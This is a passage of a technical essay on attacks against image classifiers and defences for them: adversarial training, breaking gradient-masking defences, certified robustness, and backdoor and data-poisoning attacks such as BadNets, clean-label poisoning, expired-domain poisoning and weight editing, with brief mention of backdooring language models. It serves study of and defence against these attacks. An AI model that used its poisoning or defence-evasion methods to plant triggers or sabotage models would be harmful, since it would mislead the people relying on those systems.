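so a weight is worth having only if its feature separates the classes by more than an attacker can shift it. Take the two features that averaged 1 and 0.05 for cats, and −1 and −0.05 for dogs, when the attacker could shift each by 0.1. A weight of 1 on the strong feature adds 0.9 to the average worst-case lead. A weight of 1 on the faint feature takes 0.05 away. Adversarial training therefore drops the faint feature, at some cost in ordinary accuracy.

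Many developers control this trade-off with a loss called TRADES, which has a term for clean images and a term for stability:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,D\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)$$

D measures how much the probabilities change when the attacker alters the image, and β sets how much weight that change gets. The best value of β varies. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on a transformer, which lowered clean accuracy by two points without improving robustness.

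Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. In an ordinary training step, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the layers' inputs. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes about two thirds as much computation as an ordinary step. Ten attack steps are therefore equivalent to nearly seven ordinary ones, and the final update on clean and altered images adds about two more. This is consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of nine times the computation of ordinary training. Their best network also needed 300 million computer-generated training images, for a task with ten categories and pictures 32 pixels wide.

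Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed for adversarial training in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained mostly on half-width images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. Halving the width cut the computation by three quarters and lowered clean accuracy by only 2.5 points and robust accuracy by only 2.0. They used the computation they saved to train a transformer with a billion weights on a data set of more than a billion images.

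### How much accuracy is left?

Most published figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, or follow its method. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes Square Attack and improved versions of projected gradient descent. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under all four.

The ImageNet rows for ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L below come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which confirmed the figures on 1,000 images.

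| Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, limit 8/255** | | | |
| Undefended WideResNet | convolutional | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | convolutional | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | convolutional | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| **ImageNet, limit 4/255** | | | |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 78.8% | 60.1% |
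| Swin-L | transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | transformer | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The two halves of the table aren't comparable, because the ImageNet attacks are allowed to change each pixel value by only half as much as the others. Progress also seems to have slowed. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboards dates from 2024, and Reznik and colleagues still treated ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L as state of the art in November 2026, so the best figures in the table are probably close to the current record.

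The defended network's clean accuracy is 93.68 per cent, 1.1 points below the undefended network's 94.78. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison scores 99.5 per cent, so the defended network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as that model on unaltered pictures. Some of that gap comes from differences in design and training data. When Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

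More training data reduces the clean accuracy lost through robust training. Using only the real CIFAR-10 training pictures, Wu and colleagues got 77.2 per cent clean accuracy and 56.9 per cent robust accuracy against a 40-step attack. With nine generated pictures for every real one, the same design reached 94.4 per cent clean accuracy and 73.8 per cent robust accuracy. I think a shortage of data therefore explains much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness, but not all of it, since ordinary models still have higher clean accuracy.

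Scale alone won't close the gap on CIFAR-10, however. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. From a small experiment, they estimated that people would also score about 90 per cent on the altered images. A change of 8/255 made about a tenth of these tiny pictures look like something else, so their original labels no longer fitted, and perfect robust accuracy would be the wrong goal for changes of this size.

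A high score under one limit doesn't guarantee much under another. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model only against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel value, and it scored 71.0 per cent against those. It scored 70.4 per cent when the limit was a Euclidean length of 2, but 46.7 per cent when the limit was a total change of 75 summed over all pixel values, which is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white. A smaller convolutional model, ConvNeXt-B, fell from 55.8 to 21.2 per cent on the same comparison. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a broader test of 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Against the worst of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

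Robust models also don't necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The average has to be 50 per cent, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches each choice, but the experiment does show that no classifier matched people clearly more often than the others. Better evidence that robust models differ from people comes from 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

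### Defences that hid the gradient

Many earlier defences had excellent test results but almost no robustness. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 levels before the network receives the picture. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the backward pass returns a zero gradient for every pixel. Projected gradient descent then has no gradient to follow, and the developer measures a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy.

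Adversarial examples still exist after pixel values are rounded to 16 levels. These levels are 17 apart on the original 256-level scale, so a change of 8 pushes about half of all pixel values across a rounding boundary in whichever direction the attacker wants. Those values then jump by 17, so the average shift is still about 8. To find the right directions, the attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass and leaves it out of the backward pass. The resulting gradient is close enough to be useful because a rounded picture is close to the original.

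Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this problem and developed attacks for three forms of it, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains in more detail:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step such as rounding. The attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.
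- **Random gradients** arise when the defence resizes the picture or switches off parts of the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as designers of printed patterns do for camera conditions.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence passes the picture through a network again and again. If each of 50 rounds halves the gradient, less than a trillionth of it is left. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

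They tried these attacks on nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year, and circumvented seven.

Robustness results are suspect if one long step beats many small ones, or if an attacker without the weights beats one who has them. The second problem occurred with the digit classifier on which projected gradient descent, which uses the weights, left 36.0 per cent robust accuracy and random search, which doesn't, left 2.4 per cent. An attack is broken if it ever fails with no limit on how much it can change the picture, because it could then replace the picture with a different one.

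The best response is adaptive testing, in which the tester studies the defence and designs an attack for it. This takes skill and time, and it can still miss weaknesses. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and others found that they could break many defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. As a compromise, RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model, flags results that look unreliable, and replaces a score when someone finds a better attack.

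The list shows why both steps are necessary. Five published defences on it have robust accuracy of 7.4 per cent or less, and three of these appeared at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. The robust accuracy of one of the three fell from 18.5 per cent under AutoAttack to 7.4 per cent after the testers repeated Square Attack 30 times.

Corrections to newer models' scores have been smaller. A 2024 method called MeanSparse modifies Bartoldson and colleagues' network and appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An attack that bypassed the modification in the backward pass reduced the score to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the original network's. Bunzel lists a MeanSparse model as the leader on ImageNet, with 62.12 per cent under AutoAttack alone, and that figure may be too high for the same reason.

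A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. A better attack can lower it, and nothing in the test shows how far.

### Proof by adding noise

A certificate puts a bound on the other side. It proves that no change within a stated limit alters the model's output on a particular input. The method that works most easily with large networks is randomized smoothing, which *Auto-ART* credits to Jeremy Cohen and others. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when someone adds random noise to the picture:

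$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η is Gaussian, and σ is its standard deviation on each pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every picture within a Euclidean distance of less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

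where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula works because the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap heavily. Moving the picture by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and most of the new cloud lies where the old one did. The probability of label A falls fastest if the boundary of A's region is a flat wall at right angles to the move. Even then, it only falls to

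$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\big)$$

while the runner-up's probability rises at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which brings both labels to exactly 50 per cent. Any shorter move leaves A ahead. The argument uses nothing about the network's design or its gradients, so it can't fail in the way the hidden-gradient defences did.

The guarantee covers only small changes to a large picture. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a 224-by-224 colour picture, a change of length 0.64 is less than half a grey level per value. The 4/255 limit in the ImageNet tests allows changes of length up to 6.1, nearly ten times as much. The classifier also has to recognise objects through heavy noise, whose typical length at σ = 0.5 is about 194, some 300 times the radius it certifies. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder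 to label.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the developer labels many noisy copies and uses a cautious estimate. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, the developer can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9. Certifying a larger radius at this noise level would require more copies. The certificate is slightly weaker than a true proof, because the estimate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high. It applies to g, which needs thousands of runs per picture, and not to the original network.

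### Checking every case

Exact verification takes the original network, a picture and a limit on the perturbation, and determines without noise or sampling whether any perturbation within that limit changes the label. This is possible because the most common non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Each unit is therefore either off or on, and once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a single weighted sum. A computer can solve that case exactly with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value of a weighted sum under linear constraints.

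Verification is difficult because there are so many cases, though the verifier can rule some out by tracking the range of values each unit can take. Suppose the limit lets one input vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and another from 0.1 to 0.3. A unit that subtracts the second from the first gets a value between 0.1 and 0.5, so it is always on. If the unit also subtracts 0.3, its value lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and the verifier has to consider both on and off. With 50 such undecided units there can be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion, and a large network may have many thousands of undecided units.

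Clever search avoids most combinations in many practical cases, but the worst case is hard for a deeper reason. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all networks would also solve a huge family of puzzles for which nobody knows a fast method. One such puzzle gives a list of conditions like "a or b or not c" and asks whether some choice of true and false meets them all. To turn it into a network, let each of n variables be a pixel value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), starting at 0.5, with a limit of 0.5. For each of the m conditions, add a term such as

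$$\min\big(1,\;a+b+(1-c)\big)$$

which reaches 1 only if the condition holds, provided the pixels are all 0 or 1. To reward pixels for being 0 or 1, add |x − 0.5| for each pixel x. Simple units can compute all of these terms. Their sum reaches m + n/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could always say quickly whether the sum can reach that value would solve every such puzzle quickly.

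Developers can avoid the combinatorial explosion by computing only the range of values each unit can take. This takes little computation, but the ranges are often too wide. For example, if a unit subtracts a value between 0 and 1 from itself, the result is always 0, but a method that tracks the two ranges separately gives a range from -1 to 1. A robustness certificate based on such ranges is still valid, but failing to find one doesn't prove that an attack exists.

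Training can make the ranges narrower, but it also makes the network less accurate. RobustBench lists a five-layer convolutional network from 2020 with a proven accuracy of 32.24 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AutoAttack left it with 32.64 per cent, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. But its accuracy on clean images is only 44.73 per cent. The leading adversarially trained network has 73.71 per cent under attack and 93.68 per cent on clean images, but its robustness has not been proven. Most developers would choose the second network, and I think they would usually be right.

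### Covering up the patch

Defences that assume small changes to an image don't help against a printed patch. Masking defences rely on the patch covering only one area. PatchCleanser (Xiang et al., 2022) covers different parts of the picture in turn and compares the resulting labels.

The masks must be large enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For a patch 16 pixels wide in a 224-by-224 picture, six rows of six masks are enough if each mask is 50 pixels wide. The developer tests a clean picture with each of the 36 masks alone and with all 630 pairs. If the model labels the picture correctly every time, the picture is certified, and the defence will recover its label whatever patch of that size an attacker adds.

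The defence first applies each mask alone. If no mask changes the label, the defence keeps it. For a patched version of a certified picture, that label must be correct, because one of the masks covered the patch. If a mask does change the label, the defence adds each second mask to it in turn, and accepts the new label only if none of them changes it. A first mask that covers the patch passes this test with the correct label, because the result is the same as a clean picture with two masks. A wrong label can't pass, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label.

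This guarantee starts from a clean picture, but in practice nobody can be sure that a camera's picture is clean. The PatchCleanser rule can never certify a patched picture that misleads the model, because the label changes when a mask covers the patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using up to four masks. It certifies a patched picture if covering one area gives a label that no three further masks can change.

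The method was tested on ImageNet with a vision transformer and compared with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser. The attacked set consisted of 500 images, each with a 16-pixel patch added.

| Result with a 16-pixel patch | MRCert | PatchCURE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures: correct label | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Clean pictures: correct label and certificate | 57.8% | 63.5% |
| Attacked pictures: correct label | 62.4% | 67.6% |
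| Attacked pictures that misled the undefended model: correct label and certificate | 35.1% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues' claim that PatchCURE "fails completely" is true only of the last row. PatchCURE recovered more of the correct labels, and the undefended model got only 14.6 per cent of the attacked pictures right. MRCert adds a way to tell which answers are safe to rely on. This could be useful if an operator can send the uncertified pictures to a person.

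A 16-pixel patch covers only half of one per cent of the picture. With a 32-pixel patch, the share of clean pictures that were both correctly labelled and certified fell to 39.5 per cent for MRCert and 53.4 per cent for PatchCURE. MRCert took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set on one consumer graphics card. That is about two and a half seconds per picture, too slow for live video on similar hardware.

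### Changes outside the certificate

Trusov and colleagues list the main drawbacks of certified defences as lower accuracy, heavy computation and guarantees that cover only small changes under one chosen measure. The smoothing certificate with a radius of 0.64 doesn't even cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which has a length of 1.73. It also doesn't cover brightening the whole picture by two grey levels, a change nobody would notice but which has a length of about 3. Changes outside the radius may be harmless, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they are.

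Other kinds of change need separate proofs. A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover a patch, and a certificate for one patch doesn't cover several stickers, like those researchers have put on stop signs. A patterned car or sweatshirt can fill far more of the picture than a 32-pixel square. Rotation, blur or a new camera angle can change a picture by a large Euclidean distance while leaving the object easy for a person to recognize.

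A certificate also shows only that the answer is stable. If the model confidently labels a clean picture of a cyclist as a signpost, that wrong label can have a certificate too. Published certified accuracies exclude such cases because the researchers have the correct labels, which aren't available for new images from a street camera.

Finally, each certificate covers only one picture. MRCert certifies the correct label for 57.8 per cent of clean test pictures, and the other 42.2 per cent get a wrong label or no certificate. An operator can't tell from this average which group a new picture will fall into, so a guarantee for the next frame requires running the check on that frame. With smoothing, that can mean labelling 100,000 noisy copies of it.

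## Patterns planted during training

Adversarial training and certificates deal with weaknesses that a network develops during normal training. Someone who can tamper with the training data or the weights can also add a weakness on purpose. This added weakness, called a backdoor or trojan, is hidden behaviour that is activated by a trigger and does not affect ordinary inputs.

The weights of the finished network largely determine what the pattern in an adversarial example looks like. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first chooses a pattern, called the trigger, such as a yellow square or a pair of sunglasses, and then makes the network respond to it. The attacker needs no gradients or queries to use the trigger later. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changes, because they don't contain the trigger.

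A planted trigger and an adversarial pattern can be hard to tell apart from the outside. If a sticker makes a network misread every stop sign, someone may have planted it as a trigger during training or optimised it afterwards. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes this as a recurring problem in TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The programme's testers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that the planted triggers would stand out.

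### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the founding case in *BadNets*. They imagined a customer who pays a contractor to train a network and accepts it if it does well on images the contractor hasn't seen. They started with handwritten digits. To the training set they added copies of some images with one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is otherwise dark, and gave the copies wrong labels. In one version, every marked digit got the label of the next digit up. The convolutional network trained on this set mislabelled 0.48 per cent of clean digits, against 0.50 per cent for one trained only on clean images, and gave more than 99 per cent of marked digits the planted label. The attack still worked when marked images made up only a tenth of the training set.

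They then trained the detector Faster R-CNN on 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. They pasted a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
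| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The overall averages don't show a 12-point drop in accuracy on speed-limit signs for the network trained with the bomb trigger. A customer could notice the drop by comparing each category with an honestly trained network, but a customer who has outsourced the training probably doesn't have one.

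Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. A test on one sign can't establish a success rate, but a plain yellow square has no fine detail that a camera could fail to capture.

Finally, Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, keeping its convolutional layers fixed. It scored 74.9 per cent on clean signs and 61.6 per cent on marked ones. A network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points on marked signs, so most of the drop came from the backdoor. When they multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-sensitive units by 20 before the retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent on marked signs and 68.3 per cent on clean ones. After retraining, the backdoor still caused errors on marked signs but no longer switched them to one chosen label.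 Retraining every layer might have weakened it further.

### Why the network learns the trigger

The earlier picture of a cat had logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox. Suppose an attacker changes a corner pixel that is 0 in every clean picture to 1, and relabels the picture "dog", which makes the loss 2.17. If training gives that pixel a weight of 5 towards dog, the dog logit rises to 7, its probability rises to 95 per cent, and the loss falls to 0.05. On a clean picture, the new weight contributes 5 × 0 = 0. Gradient descent can therefore fit the poisoned pictures without increasing the loss on any clean picture.

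A set of photographs rarely has a pixel that is dark in every image, so a network trained on photographs needs a detector for a pattern that seldom occurs by chance. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in their digit networks that responded to the trigger. They found none in their traffic-sign networks, but some groups of units in the last convolutional layer of those networks were active only when the trigger was present.

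Other kinds of model learn triggers too. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that trigger attacks succeeded 96.7 to 100 per cent of the time on two sets of small greyscale images, against models that included linear classifiers and random forests. These attacks lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 3.3 percentage points, whereas flipping labels without adding a trigger lowered it noticeably.

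Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out how the number of poisoned images trades off against the strength of the trigger. Let π be the poisoned share of one class and α the trigger's strength. In a linear classifier, poisoning tilts the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A marked test image then moves a distance α in that direction, so its score shifts in proportion to πα². A network that learns its own features can do more with the same data. In their model, a unit that squares its input gets a weight proportional to πα² and responds to the trigger in proportion to α², for a total of πα⁴. To keep the success rate fixed, the attacker needs

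$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(linear)}\qquad\qquad \alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(learned feature)}$$

With a hundredth as many poisoned images, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in the linear model but only 3.2 times as strong in the other model. In both models, the change in clean accuracy is of order π², which is tiny when the poisoned fraction is small.

The formulas are exact only for a single unit already aligned with the trigger, and most of the checks used artificial data with the same averages and variation as real image sets. In a separate comparison, a full network needed a weaker trigger when it could learn features than when its features were frozen, which supports the general idea. Seddik and Seddik also link their result to a 2025 finding by Alexandra Souly and others that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as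 the training set grows. The link is loose because, with a constant number of poisoned examples, π falls as the data grows and the formula still requires a stronger trigger, ten times as strong for ten thousand times as much data.

### From stickers to faint and natural triggers

A visible sticker is easy to spot in a training set, so later attackers spread the trigger out. A blended trigger mixes a faint second picture t into the whole image:

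$$x'=(1-\lambda)\,x+\lambda\,t$$

With λ = 0.1, no pixel value changes by more than a tenth of its range. WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) uses image-specific triggers. A trained function η computes a different perturbation η(x) for every image x, so the poisoned images share no fixed pattern that an inspector could look for.

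Most of these triggers are useful only to someone who can edit the image file. Ordinary objects are more practical for use in front of a camera. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, trained 50 networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger, such as sunglasses, a hat, a bow tie or a false moustache. The networks misidentified an average of 99 per cent of faces with the trigger and correctly identified 98 per cent of those without it. The accessories were added digitally, so these rates would probably be lower for people wearing real ones. Some networks in a further set responded only when two objects appeared together.

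An attacker may not need to edit the pictures. Reese and colleagues describe semantic backdoors, where the attacker picks something already present in some photographs, such as a red car, and changes only the labels of those photographs.

### Poisoning with correct labels

Anyone who looks through the training set may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. Clean-label attacks avoid such mismatches by altering only images that already belong to the target category. For example, an attacker adds a faint trigger to a picture of a dog and keeps the label "dog", hoping that the network will learn to associate the trigger with dogs.

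This is harder because the network can already recognise the dog. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct label's logit is p − 1, where p is that label's probability. For the relabelled cat in the example above, p is 0.11 and the gradient is −0.89. For a real dog recognised with 95 per cent confidence, the gradient is −0.05, about an eighteenth as strong, so training does much less to make the network use the trigger.

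The measured results fit this. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two older clean-label attacks succeeded only 48.18 and 1.78 per cent of the time when a tenth of the target category carried the trigger. The researchers had to poison half the category to get attacks strong enough for their tests.

Other clean-label attacks use collisions in feature space, an approach that *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) traces to a 2018 method called Poison Frogs. The attacker alters a dog picture so that its representation in a late layer resembles that of a particular cat picture, while people still see a dog. Training on the altered picture with the label "dog" then makes the network more likely to label that cat picture "dog" too.

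Checking by eye may not help much. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people looked at groups of five images and tried to pick out the poisoned one. They did no better than chance, even though the researchers had told them what triggers typically look like.

### How little poison is enough?

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) report the best recent measurements on image classifiers in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. They trained ResNet-18 on four image data sets. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.3 per cent of the training set (150 images) with a BadNets-style patch gave the attack a 100 per cent success rate and left clean accuracy at 94.7 per cent, the same as without poison. The table shows results for the same dose on the other three data sets. The last two attacks leave the labels correct.

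| Attack, with 0.3% poisoned | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 success | Tiny ImageNet success | Imagenette success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 73.3% | – | – | – |
| BadNets (patch) | 73.5% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 73.6% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| WaNet (warping) | 66.6% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack (fewer colours) | 73.0% | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
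| Narcissus (correct labels) | 72.8% | 33.1% | 99.0% | 13.6% |
| Grond (correct labels) | 74.7% | 43.5% | 74.3% | 1.8% |

Crude patches need the smallest amount of poisoned data, and subtler triggers are less reliable. All the attacks did worst on Imagenette, perhaps because it has fewer than 10,000 training pictures, so 0.3 per cent is only about 28. If so, the number of poisoned pictures matters as well as the share. A backdoor can also visibly reduce accuracy on clean pictures. WaNet lowered it by nearly seven points on CIFAR-100.

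Poisoning an even smaller share of the data sometimes fails completely. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three attacks on a model that answers questions about pictures had no effect when 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned. But a poor trigger may be the cause of such a failure. *TooBad* (2026), which attacks image generators, reports that with 0.2 per cent of the data poisoned, an optimised trigger worked 68.4 per cent of the time, while earlier methods never worked.

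In theory, one training example can be enough to plant a pattern. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, choose a random direction, which in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to every clean example. They add one very long example in that direction to the training data, which forces the classifier to respond to it, and later add the same direction to any input they want to control. However, for 50,000 pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, their guarantee for linear classifiers requires an example at least about 4,000 times as long as the limit on clean ones, far beyond what an image file can hold. Much shorter examples worked in their experiments, but they didn't study whether a simple check for outliers would catch them.

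### Scraped data, hired trainers and downloaded weights

An attacker can get poisoned pictures into a training set by publishing them where developers collect data. Many large image data sets are lists of links and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those links. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) points out that some of the linked domains have expired, so anyone can buy them and serve different pictures. For $60 or less a year, a buyer could control at least 0.01 per cent of any of the data sets examined, or about 230,000 pictures in the largest, which has 2.3 billion.

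Older collections of faces were more exposed. For FaceScrub, released in 2014, $1,000 was enough to buy control of at least 0.61 per cent of the pictures, or about 600 of roughly 100,000. The buyer can't change the name attached to a link, but putting someone else's face under that name has the same effect. The share is twice the dose in Tajalli and colleagues' table. However, the attacker needs enough pictures under one name, and these would probably be scattered over many. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, would reveal a swapped picture. FaceScrub supplied hashes, but almost all the download tools didn't check them.

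A hired trainer has much more freedom. The contractor in Gu and colleagues' scenario can choose the poisoned pictures, change the training settings or edit the weights by hand. An attack called DFBA edits one channel in each layer and uses no poisoned data, so even a complete and accurate record of the training data would not rule out such a backdoor. In Tajalli and colleagues' tests, DFBA worked every time on all four data sets and lowered clean accuracy by between 0.1 and 3.3 points.

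Developers who download a trained network have to trust both its maker and the site that hosts it. People readily download models from strangers. *Customization under Fire* (2026) reports a test in which harmless add-ons for image generators, uploaded to a public site, soon gained more than 100 downloads. The malicious versions stayed private.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues found that training that nobody has tampered with can still produce something similar to a backdoor, which they call a natural trojan. The network learns a shortcut from ordinary data, and someone could later exploit it. A network that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. A classifier of satellite photographs may learn that schools have football pitches and military bases usually don't, so an army could disguise a base by building a pitch.

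Suppose a data set contains 1,000 schools, 600 of them with pitches, and 1,000 bases, 10 of them with pitches. A site with a pitch is then a school 98 per cent of the time. If the network mislabels all ten bases that have pitches, its overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. An ordinary accuracy test misses both this shortcut and a planted trigger because few of the test images cause the error.

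The TrojAI team members who studied these weaknesses prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent. They optimised patches against both clean and backdoored traffic-sign networks. Large patches often worked on both. Small patches on the sign, about the size of the planted triggers, were weaker. Except for those that had rediscovered a planted trigger, none worked more than 80 per cent of the time, while planted triggers worked almost every time. Many of these networks had some training against attacks, so ordinary networks may be more vulnerable. The experiment tested adversarial patches, so it provides little evidence about shortcuts like the football pitch.

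A second experiment came closer to those. The team trained a vision transformer on satellite photographs and compared its error rates under different conditions, such as the time of day, for the same type of building. If the error rate is p among n photographs taken in one condition and p′ among n′ others, and p* is the rate for both groups together, the score is

$$z=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}$$

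For military facilities, photographs taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from the rest with a score of −14.3. This is very unlikely to be chance, even though the team tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score. But the score doesn't measure the size of the difference. With an overall error rate of 25 per cent, the difference could be 9 percentage points if each group had 10,000 photographs, or 28 points if each had 1,000. Photographs taken at different hours may also show different places, so the hour itself may not cause the errors. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

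Natural trojans make it hard to tell a flaw from an attack, because a network's weights contain no record of anyone's intentions. A labeller who carelessly mislabels photographs containing red cars could produce the same training set as someone planting a semantic backdoor. Attackers also create weaknesses they didn't intend. Raj and colleagues found that some backdoored face-recognition networks responded to accessories other than the one they had planted. The origin of a weakness makes little difference to someone the system misidentifies, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether the developer was careless or somebody committed sabotage.

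### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

No planted trigger seems to have been recorded in a deployed vision system. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Tests that applied TrojAI's detection methods to models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes a search for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. That search also found no evidence of poisoning.

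None of the real incidents that Reese and colleagues list involved a trigger in a vision model. Attackers have hidden malicious code in model files so that it runs when someone loads the model, and have tried to shift what Gmail's spam filter treats as spam. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training by tampering with its code.

The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, since criminals often have easier options, such as stealing a password or covering a face. But this evidence is weaker than it would be for an attack that visibly breaks something. A backdoored camera system would pass its accuracy tests, and if a trigger made it miss a car or misidentify a face, the operator would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

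## Searching a finished model for a planted pattern

Someone has to search the finished model for a backdoor, because an operator who puts every odd result down to ordinary error won't notice when one is triggered. The searcher is usually a buyer who has the weights and some clean images, but neither the training data nor the trigger. One method, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. The other, weight analysis, looks for unusual statistics in the parameters without running the model. Both find many of the backdoors that researchers plant for practice. Theorists have proved that some backdoors would escape any practical search, but the proofs cover fewer real networks than the papers' titles suggest.

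### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and others published in 2019, is the standard example of trigger inversion. A pattern usually has to cover or outweigh much of the picture to make a clean network label every picture "dog", but a small patch is enough if the network has a planted trigger for "dog".

For each label t, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern p and a mask m that together make the network give that label to a whole set of clean images:

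$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}L\big((1-m)\odot x_k+m\odot p,\;t\big)+\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

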